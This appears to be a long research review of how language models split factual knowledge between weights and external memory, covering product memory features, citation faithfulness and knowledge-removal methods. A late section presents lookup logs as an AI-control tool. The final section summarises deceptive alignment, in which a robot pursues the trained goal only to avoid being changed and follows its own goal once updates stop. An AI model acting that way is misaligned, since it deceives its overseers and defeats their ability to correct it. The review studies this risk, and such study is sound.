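Even a perfect annotator would leave a lot of general knowledge in the main weights. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that gives Napoleon's date and place of birth and his mother's name. The model should learn that he had a mother and was born somewhere at some time, because this is true of everyone, and should look up the particulars. By this rule, the weights would also keep facts such as that embassies are usually in capitals or that malaria causes fever. So these models are not a test of whether a network can reason without general knowledge, and the strongest objections to moving every fact out of the weights don't apply to them.

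Facts still have to be separated from other text sentence by sentence, and in practice another language model does this. For Co-LMLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the facts in 60,000 documents according to written guidelines, and two smaller models were trained to imitate it. Feldman and colleagues checked 790 of the resulting annotations, mostly by having Claude Opus 5 judge them. Claude rejected 189, almost a third of them because the marked text wasn't a real fact. The annotators missed only 19 of 723 facts. Some of the questions they wrote revealed other facts, which the model being trained could then learn.

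These choices are hard to reverse. A developer can delete a database entry at any time, but facts that the annotators left in the running text are stored in the weights, and moving them to the database later would require retraining. Co-LMLM's weights did keep some facts. With lookups blocked, it scored about half as high as the ordinary model on TriviaQA, two thirds as high on T-REx, and over 90% as high on PopQA's rare subjects. The PopQA figure is probably so high because the ordinary model knew so little about those subjects that many of its correct answers were guesses.

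### Evidence from larger models

All of these results come from models much smaller than the leading ones. The largest model trained from scratch with masked facts has 382 million parameters, while the main network of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has more than a thousand times as many. The memory networks work with main models of up to 14 billion parameters, but those models had already learned their facts through ordinary training.

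Using larger models could change the outcome in either direction. The ordinary models in these experiments remember little, so a small model with a database can beat them easily. A larger network memorises more, so the database would add less, and the network might also learn more from the sentences that the annotators missed. But only tests on a large model can show whether leaving out particulars affects long arguments in medicine or law, where reasoning is hard to separate from detailed knowledge.

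Co-LMLM finds facts by comparing its current internal vectors with an index of vectors it produced at the end of its main training run. Fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a finished model, changes the network, so new queries may no longer match the old index. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the index, and they haven't yet tried the method on a larger model.

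## What deployed assistants and agents keep in memory

Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use memory mostly to store information about one user that training could not have supplied, such as an employer or a food allergy, whereas an LMLM's database stores facts about the world. The assistant's memory is kept outside the model, and software copies parts of it into the model's context.

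### Chat assistants

Claude can carry information from one chat to another in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it saves notes by topic during a conversation, and it can also search old chats when the user refers to them. The search appears in the chat as a step, with links to the conversations it used. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced the current form of the notes in August 2026. The older system summarised conversations afterwards and updated the summary every 24 hours, so a changed deadline could take a day to reach the next chat.

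ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes, which it usually wrote only when the user said something like "remember this". A year later, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts, the company added a background process that reads many past chats and writes memories from them. A stronger version followed in June 2026, partly to fix notes that go out of date. For example, if a note recorded that a user was going to Singapore in July, the older system might still suggest takeaway food there after the user had flown home. The new process rewrites the note to record that the trip is over.

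The model receives the output of "dreaming" as context, so the process doesn't consolidate memories into a slow store, unlike the memory replay in complementary learning systems that its name recalls.

Users can't see everything this process stores. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary users see may omit details, and that the list of sources under an answer may not include every factor that shaped the answer. Anthropic promises Claude users a complete list of topics, each of which they can open and edit.

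Google's Gemini stores what users type into its settings or ask it to remember, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Gemini can also draw on past chats and, with the user's permission, on Gmail, Photos, and search and YouTube history. In March 2026, Google offered this wider access only to paying adults in the United States.

### Coding agents

A coding agent reads and changes the files of a software project, often over many sessions. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, starts each session with an empty context and loads two kinds of text. People write the first kind in CLAUDE.md files, which might give the command for running tests or explain where certain code belongs. Claude writes the second kind, mostly from corrections and decisions made during the work. It keeps an index of these notes and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index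 at the start. It opens the longer notes when it needs them.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex stops adding AGENTS.md instruction files to the context once they total 32 kilobytes, unless the user raises the limit. OpenAI's *Memories* describes the notes that Codex writes for itself, which were off by default in May 2026. When a user switches them on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while and then turns the useful parts into files on the user's computer.

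| Store | Who writes it | When it enters the context | Can the user read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: topics | Claude, or the user by editing | In later chats | Yes, all of it |
| Claude: past chats | The user and Claude, by talking | When Claude searches them | Yes |
| ChatGPT: saved memories | ChatGPT, often at the user's request | When they seem relevant | Yes, as a list |
| ChatGPT: dreaming | A background process | When it seems relevant | Partly, through a summary |
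| Gemini: saved information | The user, or Gemini on request | In later chats | Yes, in the settings |
| Claude Code: CLAUDE.md | The user or a team | At the start; files for subfolders when needed | Yes |
| Claude Code: own notes | Claude | Part of the index at the start, the rest when needed | Yes |
| Codex: AGENTS.md | The user or a team, or Codex on request | Before work starts | Yes |
| Codex: own notes | Codex, in the background | In later sessions | Yes |
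| Skills (see below) | The user or a team, sometimes from a recording | A short description first, the rest when the agent picks the skill | Yes |

Length limits matter because everything in the context competes for the model's attention. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md file, since Claude follows longer ones less reliably. If two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either. Developers who need a rule to hold every time have to enforce it with ordinary software, such as a script that runs before each change.

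### Facts, preferences and procedures

Anthropic sorts Claude Code's own notes into four types. User notes record the user's role, expertise and preferences. Feedback notes record corrections and approaches the user has approved. Project notes cover deadlines and decisions, and reference notes give the location of outside information, such as a list of known bugs. Claude doesn't save what it can work out by reading the code, a rule close to the first section's definition of a fact.

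Preferences are harder to classify. "The user is vegetarian" is a fact about a person, but once it is in the context, it also works as an instruction to suggest only vegetarian recipes.

Procedures don't fit the simple division. If an entry in CLAUDE.md grows into a series of steps, Anthropic advises moving it to a "skill". OpenAI's *Customization* describes a skill as a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, reference documents and small programs. Its example is a skill for recording changes to a project in Codex. The agent must never add all the changed files at once, and must put new features, tests and documentation into separate groups, in a fixed order, with a short message for each. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the agent at first sees only the skill's name, description and location. It loads the instructions if the task matches, and runs the programs only if it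 needs them.

People don't always have to write these procedures down. OpenAI announced in June that some Codex users could record themselves doing a task once on a Mac and have the software turn the recording into a skill (*ChatGPT Business*, 2026). A related feature, Computer History, logs clicks and typing in approved applications and converts them into text summaries. It sometimes suggests a new skill when it detects repeated work, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

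So memory also holds know-how, and one demonstration can be enough to put it there, whereas the theory of complementary learning systems assigns skills to the slow store. One could reply that a written procedure is useful only to a model that already has the relevant general ability. For example, the instructions for recording changes don't explain how to tell a new feature from a test, or how to write a clear sentence. On this view, the weights hold the ability to program and the skill only states how one team likes the work done, which is a kind of fact.

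This works for the written instructions but not for the programs. If a skill includes a program that checks an invoice, the model only has to start it and the computer carries out each step, so the know-how is outside the network. A better description of the division is that weights hold what is useful across many users and tasks, while the external store holds what is specific to one user or likely to change. The bandit agents divided their knowledge in a similar way.

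However, the memory in these products is weak evidence about how a learned system would divide its knowledge by itself. The assistants' weights don't change during use, so anything new, whether fact or procedure, has to be stored as text. Engineers decided in advance where new information would go, as they did for the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine.

Users can run a crude ablation, since Claude and ChatGPT both allow chats without memory. In a comparison published by OpenAI, a user asked what equipment would automate the flash in their underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT explained which types of parts had to match, while with memory it had details of the user's camera and both flashes and recommended a particular trigger. ChatGPT kept its general competence without memory, but this is a single example chosen by the developer, and ChatGPT also searched the web in both cases.

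### Closed-book scores and scores with search

A developer can choose whether an assistant gets facts about the world from its weights or from search. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly from its weights, and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 9%. In March 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 90% and 88% for versions of the two models that could search the web, which reduced the gap between them from about 30 points to 2.

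The comparison is somewhat biased toward search. OpenAI trained the search versions specially to search, the questions state exactly what to look up, and because the questions are public, a search may occasionally find the test itself. With weaker retrieval, the benefit of search can disappear, as it did for Qwen3-8B in the tests of Deep Fusion Memory.

Reasoning depends much less on a model's size than factual recall does. In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Without search, o3 correctly answered 49% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and o4-mini answered 20%. But o4-mini scored slightly higher on that year's AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, with 92.7% to o3's 88.9% when neither used tools. Contest problems need few outside facts, though, so the result may not extend to medicine or law.

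The largest models were still gaining facts in 2025. In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, compared with 54.5% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they tested. DeepSeek and Qwen have since added large lookup tables to their models, which gives them more room for facts. But scores on obscure facts don't closely track general usefulness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then among the best models for programming, scored only 29.3% in Google's comparison.

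### The forecast of a small "cognitive core"

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects at least some models to keep fewer facts in their weights. In a June 2025 post he described a race to build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" and runs all the time on every personal computer. It wouldn't store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognise the name and could look the date up.

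That October, Karpathy gave a more specific forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought that in 20 years a core of about a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation and recognise when it needed to look something up. He said current models are so large because most of their training text is junk, and much of the network goes to memorising it. He also thought that too much knowledge may hold models back, because they rely on what they have memorised.

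Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described a similar ideal in June 2025, without saying when it might be achieved. His ideal was a very small model with superhuman reasoning, access to every tool and a trillion tokens of context. The larger of the two context sizes in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code is a million tokens, one millionth of that.

The figures support part of Karpathy's forecast. With search, a small model nearly matches a larger one on simple factual questions, and o4-mini shows that a smaller model can know many fewer facts than a larger one without being worse at mathematics. HRM-Text also did well at school mathematics despite its small size. But the largest models know more than they used to, which suggests that their developers still think it worthwhile to store facts in the weights. This doesn't refute the forecast, which runs to about 2045 and doesn't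 require large models to disappear.

Recognising what to look up is the difficult part, as in the malaria example, and Co-LMLM sometimes failed at this. Karpathy accepts a version of this objection, saying that a model needs some basic knowledge because it couldn't think properly if it had to look everything up. His core therefore drops rare facts and keeps common ones, which is close to the mixture view. Nobody yet knows how many facts an expert in medicine needs to keep, and none of these scores measures it.

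### Moving experience into the weights

Other researchers want models to store more in their weights by continuing to learn after release. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare today's models to a patient with amnesia who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. They describe a transformer as working at two extreme speeds, with attention adapting to every new token and the feed-forward weights no longer changing once training ends.

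Their proposal, the Continuum Memory System, fills in the speeds between. It replaces a feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that go on learning during use, each at its own pace. In simplified form, block ℓ keeps its weights fixed for C_ℓ tokens and then makes one update:

θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − η_ℓ Σ g_t

where θ_ℓ stands for the block's weights, η_ℓ for the step size and g_t for the correction that token t calls for, and the sum runs over the last C_ℓ tokens. Suppose three blocks have intervals of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens. A text of 50,000 tokens then changes the first block 100 times, the second ten times and the third once. The first adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while the third changes little and keeps information longer. If a fast block forgets something, a slower one may still hold it, so the model can partly recover it.

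The full model, Hope, combines this chain with a module based on Titans, the architecture that adjusts a memory network while in use. In Titans, training fixes the rules for what to write to memory and how strongly, but Hope also adjusts those rules as it reads.

One experiment added the chain to an already trained Llama 3 model and trained it further. The model then had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, one after the other from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of the first language after studying the second. Each additional update speed in the chain restored some of the loss, and with three the model did almost as well as when it studied only one language. Standard transformers still did better than Hope at recalling exact items from short texts, so attention remains the better store for recent details.

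A language has both arbitrary words and general rules, and the chain of blocks had to learn both. The chain sorts information by how long it should last and does not separate facts from reasoning. If this approach succeeds, an inspector will not be able to assume that a fast-changing part holds only facts.

Another route is sparse memory finetuning, which Lin and colleagues tested. A developer could use it to train a model on selected parts of its experience in deployment, perhaps as a removable add-on, but so far researchers have mostly used it to teach small models lists of facts.

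### How close continual learning is

People who expect continual learning soon argue that most of the ingredients exist. Models already hold more knowledge in their weights than any person does, and they can learn a new notation from a few examples in the context. They lack a connection between the weights and the context, which designs such as Hope begin to supply. Patel expects human-level AI later than many people at the leading companies do. His first reason is that models lack continual learning, so a solution could bring that date forward considerably.

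The experiments are still small. The largest in the original Titans paper trained a 760-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. Cost is another obstacle. A company can now process many users' requests together because they share the same weights, but a model that learned from each user would need separate, changing weights for each. Li's edits to a lookup table would make this cheaper, although recall was unreliable. Suitable training text is also scarce, since books and web pages rarely record someone failing at a task, receiving feedback and doing better the next time.

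Written notes may also prove good enough for many jobs. A new employee takes months to learn how an organisation works, but an agent can read a well-kept file on the subject in seconds. Skills that nobody can put into words are harder to handle this way. A model doesn't become an expert negotiator by reading a description of how one negotiates, so learning in the weights may have a lasting advantage for such skills.

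The products described above use text memory, search, instruction files and skills. Updating the weights from an individual's conversations, whether through Hope, sparse memory or edited table entries, is still found only in research papers. Chats can reach the weights by a slower route, since OpenAI may use personal accounts' chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns this off. This training changes a model that everyone shares and isn't designed to help it remember one person.

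## Reading, tracing and removing what a model knows

When an assistant stores "the user is allergic to peanuts" as a line of text, anyone with access can read, correct or delete it. People who inspect AI systems would like to do the same with every fact a model has learned. If those facts were all in a readable store, an inspector could list them, see which ones the model used for a given answer, correct the false ones and delete the private or dangerous ones.

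Listing what a model knows requires entries that a person can understand. Tracing an answer requires a record of everything that influenced it, not just what the model looked up. Correcting or deleting a fact works only if the model has no other copy of it and can't infer it from what remains.

### A second record beside the written reasoning

The reasoning a model writes out before it answers may leave out what produced the answer. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, an essay that appeared a few weeks before Karpathy's post on the cognitive core, argues that a model with few facts of its own would give inspectors a second record to read. The essay predicts that developers will supply the facts through search and other tools, and these would show what the model is recalling, and so part of what it is thinking about. According to the essay, this record is much harder to fake than written reasoning,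 because the model can't do the task without the facts.

Suppose an AI office assistant is asked to book a meeting room, and its log shows that it looked up who can approve payments. Even if its written reasoning mentions only rooms and times, the lookup is a reason to investigate. The essay calls this good news for AI control (preventing harm from a model whatever its aims are) but not for alignment (giving it good aims). That seems right, since a log can expose a bad plan without making the model less likely to form one.

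The argument depends on a model that lacks the facts, but Calderon and colleagues found that today's leading models have a great many. Knowledge in the weights also affects what a model looks up. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found that both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes add names from their own knowledge to their queries when searching for answers to hard questions. Asked about a cosy ramen shop near Tokyo station with a red lantern outside, for example, an agent might search for Ichiran, a familiar name that doesn't fit the clues. The log would include that search, but not the other shops the model considered and rejected before searching.

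### Separate storage that nobody can read

A lookup table like Engram stores information separately from the main weights, but an inspector can't read off what it contains, because its rows are lists of numbers that have meaning only within the network trained with them.

A log of the lookups doesn't help much either, because anyone who has the text can already work out which rows the model fetched. The gate values show only how strongly each row counted. To find out what a row contributes, an inspector has to switch it off and see which answers change. Cai and colleagues did this for facts they had just written into a table, so they knew what to look for. Doing it for unknown contents in a table with 196 billion parameters would be a research project.

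Text stores avoid this problem, and people can read both an LMLM's queries and its entries. With such systems, it is harder to tell whether the entry the model looked up determined its answer.

### What a lookup record leaves out

A citation is a familiar kind of lookup record. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a model may answer from its weights and then attach a citation that is merely plausible. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the statement also depended on the document. If a model's weights already encode the capital of Germany, it might answer "Berlin" and cite a document that confirms it. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the model would have given the same answer without the document.

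Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a replacement test to measure how often this happens. They gave models questions with five retrieved passages and looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They then changed that number throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that kept the original had used its weights.

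By this measure, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, took 1.2% of its answers from its weights. A 14-billion-parameter model of the same family took 13.3%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from the weights still included a citation. The rates depended on how far off the false date was. The 14-billion-parameter model kept its own date in 8.5% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 17.6% when it was more than a century off.

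The test is easy to get wrong. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues changed the dates in the passages but not in their titles, so a model could read the true date in a title and appear to recall it. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

They also tried programs that check whether a passage supports a claim, the usual way to verify citations. These programs did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. This is partly a flaw in the programs, since a careful reader would have noticed that the edited passages contradicted the answers from the weights. But outside an experiment, the passage and the weights usually agree, and when they do, checking whether the passage supports the answer can't show which one the answer came from.

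Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that a few copied words can change which source a model cites without changing its answer. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words of this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article was still there. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of citations moved in this way, compared with 3% for passages from the wider web. Three search agents built from the same model did no better overall. The agents' developers had trained them by rewarding correct final answers, a reward that does not depend on citing the right source.

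This result shows that a model may choose its citation by matching words. It doesn't prove that the answer came from the weights, because the pasted words gave the cartoon passage a slight connection to the answer.

Larger commercial models usually follow a document that contradicts them, but how often depends on the request. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, and supplied a sentence with a wrong answer. In one version, the sentence came with the question. In another, the model first answered from memory and then received the sentence, presented as a new source that disagreed. Jeripity Venkata also ran 100 of the questions with an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows the percentage of cases in which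 each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | Document shown at once | After answering from memory | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

The same sentence would appear in a log for all three columns, but Claude relied on it almost always in the first column and rarely in the last. An inspector who sees only that the document was in the context can't tell these cases apart.

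Models also resisted more when they knew the subject well. After answering from memory, GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. The overall rates are high partly because the models often had no correct answer for the false sentence to displace. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly, and Claude 52%.

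An instruction to ignore a document doesn't always work, even with a strong model. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) showed GPT-5.2 a passage but told it to answer from its own knowledge. It chose the answer it had previously favoured 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% when the passage plausibly supported a different one, and 71.8% when the support for a different one was absurd. For the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, their example of a plausible cause is the planet's gravity, and their example of an absurd one is a dance party.

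GPT-5.2 appears far more suggestible here than GPT-5.5 does in the table, but this may reflect differences in the tests as well as the models. Sun and colleagues used questions on which real sources disagree and showed the model full passages, while Jeripity Venkata used single false sentences and warned the model about errors. A well-argued document on a disputed question is closer to what a search engine returns, so the lower resistance that Sun and colleagues found may better reflect ordinary use.

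Details of a prompt that should be irrelevant can also affect whether a model answers from its weights or from the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to answer from their weights more often, but rewording the question alone could shift how often a model did so by as much as 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 80). With a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question, one 2.8-billion-parameter model gave the false capital 93% of the time instead of 29%. In other model families, the same kind of filler often had the opposite effect. A measurement with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to which store the same model will use with another.

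Training can make a model depend more on what it looks up. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that had access to search throughout its main training run. Without help, it did worse than ordinary models on 1,000 facts from its training documents, but supplied evidence changed its preferences more, even when the evidence was false. The inspection argument depends on this kind of model. Such a model is also easier to mislead, because anyone who can give it a false document has more influence over its answers.

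### Facts missing from the store

A store can be readable and still incomplete. Even LMLMs and Co-LMLMs still answered some factual questions with their databases off.

Switching off the store shows which facts the weights also hold, but not which copy the model will use when it has both. Abbas and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model for the disputed dates without any passages, and it produced 220 of 425. When it had the edited passages, it followed them in 191 of these 220 cases and repeated its earlier date in the other 29.

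This explains why they couldn't build a good detector. The best of the ten methods they compared measured how much the passages changed the model's prediction at the disputed word. If the model already gave a date a high probability, the passages changed little. But a small change mostly shows that the model had learned the date, which isn't evidence that it didn't use the passage. When the detector flagged an answer as coming from the weights, it was right at most 45% of the time, so flagging would have mislabelled more answers than it corrected.

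A model can also infer a deleted fact from the facts that remain. Suppose a clinic deletes the entry recording that a patient has diabetes but leaves the patient's prescription for insulin. Any model that knows what insulin is for can infer the diagnosis. To prevent this, the clinic would have to find everything else that points to the diagnosis, and there is more to find when the model reasons better. LMLMs deliberately keep the general knowledge needed for such inferences in their weights. So a model could still recover a deleted fact even if the system perfectly separated particular facts from general reasoning.

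### Labels for recall and reasoning

A developer can train a model to mark where it uses its memory, without building a separate store. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, did this with two special markers, one for recall and one for reasoning. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step solutions to questions and identified which steps needed facts, then supplied those facts in response to a second prompt. For the question of whether mixed martial arts is an original idea or comes from the Roman Colosseum games, the recall steps describe each sport and a reasoning step compares them. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on these solutions to write the markers themselves.

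The best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 82.3% on three sets of questions, compared with 78.7% for a rival method that also adds special markers. Assigning the two markers at random during training lowered the average to 79.8%, so the markers apparently helped the model organise its answers.

The labels are less useful for inspection. Jin and colleagues had another language model check whether steps marked as recall stated a fact and steps marked as reasoning contained reasoning. The recall labels passed 89–94% of the time and the reasoning labels 71–78%. But a sentence that states a fact may be something the model has just worked out, or made up to support an answer it had already chosen. Nobody changed or blocked a recall step to see whether the answer depended on it. GPT-4o also wrote the labels in the training data without access to the smaller models' internals, so that data gives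 no reason to expect the labels to match where those models get their content.

The same problem affects the researchers' count of errors. They attribute 98.3% of the model's mistakes on one set of questions, and over three quarters on the others, to reasoning instead of memory. On another set, the model got a question wrong about where a revolving door serves as a security measure. The correct answer was a bank, and the researchers say the model's knowledge was accurate but its reasoning missed this nuance. The model could equally have lacked the fact that banks use revolving doors for security.

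### Confining a subject to removable weights

To remove knowledge, a developer doesn't have to be able to read it. It is enough to know which weights hold it, and training can arrange this in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that decides which text may change which parts of a network. During training, the network replaces a value a with

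m a + (1 − m) stop(a)

where stop(a) is the same number as a, except that corrections can't pass back through it. The result always equals a, so the network's prediction doesn't change. But only the share m of the correction reaches the weights that produced a. If m is 1, those weights learn as usual, and if m is 0, they learn nothing from this piece of text by that path. The developer chooses m for each kind of text and each part of the network.

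In one demonstration, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Gradient routing confined information about the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and information about 5 to 9 to the last 16. A second network given only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and confined what it learned from the word "California" to a single number in its internal vectors. Raising that number made the model write about California. The number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not assigned those words to it. They call this effect absorption. It is useful when labels are incomplete, because what the model learns from unlabelled text on the same subject tends to end up in the same place. But deleting the part for one subject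 may also damage what the model knows about related subjects.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method by directly blocking updates to chosen weights. They reserved a small part of every layer for the subject they wanted to remove, and treated text in three ways.

| Text | Reserved weights during the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | On | Only the reserved ones |
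| Labelled as something else | Off | Only the others |
| No clear label | On | All |

The second row prepares the network to run without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. This preparation addresses the weakness in the Engram ablation, where the main network had never run without its table.

The main test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The researchers compared it with models trained without the biology articles, and with others trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science as well. When performance on other subjects was equal, the model with reserved weights did worse on biology than either group. It needed about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge.

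They then tried to teach the biology back. A model treated with RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal vectors for a subject, recovered after 13 million tokens of biology text. The model with reserved weights needed 92 million tokens, the same as the model trained without biology and the related sciences. RMU apparently hid much of the knowledge without removing it, while zeroing the reserved weights was about as lasting as never teaching the subject.

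In experiments on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the other weights as the models grew. That is encouraging, but leading models are thousands of times larger. The developer also has to choose the subject before training starts, so the method can't help with a danger that someone discovers later.

These methods separate a whole subject from the others, including both its facts and its skills. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model, which meant removing grammar as well as words. Memorisation sinks, which Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan proposed in 2025, come closer to separating particulars from general knowledge. Each training passage activates its own small set of extra neurons every time it recurs, while all passages share the rest of the network. Memorised wording tends to collect in the extra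 neurons, which the developer then removes, and general patterns in the shared ones. But a fact like the capital of France appears in thousands of different passages, so this method would treat it as a general pattern and keep it.

### Models that never learned the subject

A simpler way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text on hazardous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text. They still lacked the hazardous knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, while models that had been trained on it and then had the knowledge targeted for removal regained it far sooner.

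Filtering removes harmless text along with hazardous text, because the software that tells them apart makes mistakes. According to Shilov and colleagues, a classifier from this study caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous. Using it would remove over 8% of the training data, more than half of it harmless.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it in the context. They had learned from other subjects how to read and apply technical text, and the filter did not remove this ability. This fits the separation view, since the models lacked a set of facts but could still reason about them once they were given them. But it also limits how much removing facts can improve safety. A model with search may find the missing material, so its developer also has to control what it can retrieve. A system that keeps all its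 facts in an external store would depend completely on this control, because deleting an entry from that store doesn't remove copies elsewhere on the internet.

### Designs that aim for readable knowledge

All these methods start from a network that learns in the usual way and then try to separate, label or remove part of what it knows. Some researchers have instead proposed training networks with the goal of making their knowledge readable.

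In *Learning the Prior* (2020), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed training a system to write down what it has learned instead of storing it only in weights. The system searches for a text z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the text. The second measures how well people who have read it can predict the answer yᵢ to each training question xᵢ. These people, or a model trained to imitate them, then use the text to answer new questions.

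Beth Barnes, who called the idea imitative generalisation, explained it with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow, an ordinary network may learn that snow means husky and misclassify other breeds photographed on snow. A text could state the same rule, or it could describe a husky's face and coat. Both texts fit the training photographs, but people know that breeds don't depend on the weather, so the description of the dog scores higher on the first term.

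The main objection is that a text good enough to let people predict as well as a large network might run to millions of pages. Some of what the network has learned may also be impossible to put into words. Christiano and Barnes accept that no one person could read the text, and suggest using AI assistants that each deal with a small part and help people judge the whole. But those assistants have knowledge in their own weights, and if their answers depend on it, the text no longer contains all the knowledge people are relying on.

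Eric Drexler accepts that words may not be enough. In *QNRs* (2021), he describes "quasilinguistic neural representations", which are structured like sentences but use vectors in place of words. A vector can express a finer shade of meaning than a word, and the structure still shows how the parts relate. AI systems could write, search and share large libraries of these representations. Such a library would be separate from any one network, and developers could update it entry by entry.

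The library would be hard to inspect for the same reason as Engram's rows: its contents are vectors. People would see that two things are related, but would need a translator to know what the vectors stand for. If that translator is another network trained to produce sensible sentences, it may give a fluent translation that leaves out whatever the words can't express. The structure would make the library easier to search than a table of hashed phrases, but people still might not be able to read it.

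Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to separate a system's account of the world from the machinery that draws conclusions from it. The "Scientist AI" that he and his colleagues described in 2025 has no goals of its own. Its world model proposes theories to explain observations, and its inference network uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The two parts can differ greatly in size. The rules of Go fit on a page, but a network needs many parameters to find good moves quickly. Similarly, a compact, readable set of theories could be paired with a large network that works out what follows from them.

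But the large network would still be opaque. To answer quickly, it has to learn many conclusions in advance instead of deriving each one as needed, and it stores them in its weights. Some of these conclusions could be wrong, or out of date after someone corrects the theory they came from. For example, a person who read only the page of rules would learn nothing about the thousands of positions that the Go network has learned to recognise.

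## Goals, values and memory that changes after training

Bengio's Scientist AI would have no goals, but today's assistants and agents act on aims such as being helpful or following a company's rules. An aim isn't clearly a fact or a piece of reasoning. "Customers have 30 days to return a purchase" is a fact that a database can hold. But the stored rule has no effect on what the model does unless the model is also disposed to apply it, even when a customer pleads for an exception. If a system kept its facts in one store and its reasoning in another, its aims would probably depend on both.

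### Built-in and modelled objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, concerns learned systems that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own, which may differ from the one that training rewards. It describes two ways for the rewarded objective to get into such a system. Training may adjust the weights until the system's own objective matches the rewarded one, which the researchers call internal alignment. Or the system may work out from its input what training rewards, as part of its model of the world.

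A system can know the objective it is being trained on without having that objective itself. It may come to aim at whatever its information about that objective describes, or it may keep a different aim and do what its developers reward only so that they won't change it. Hubinger and colleagues call the first case corrigible alignment and the second deceptive alignment.

In one example, a robot wants to reach corner B of a grid, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. The robot gets five runs, and training can change it only after the first and second. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times, so a robot that plans across all five runs has reason to go to A during training. To plan this way, the robot must have a goal that extends beyond the next update, know what training rewards,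 and expect the updates to stop.

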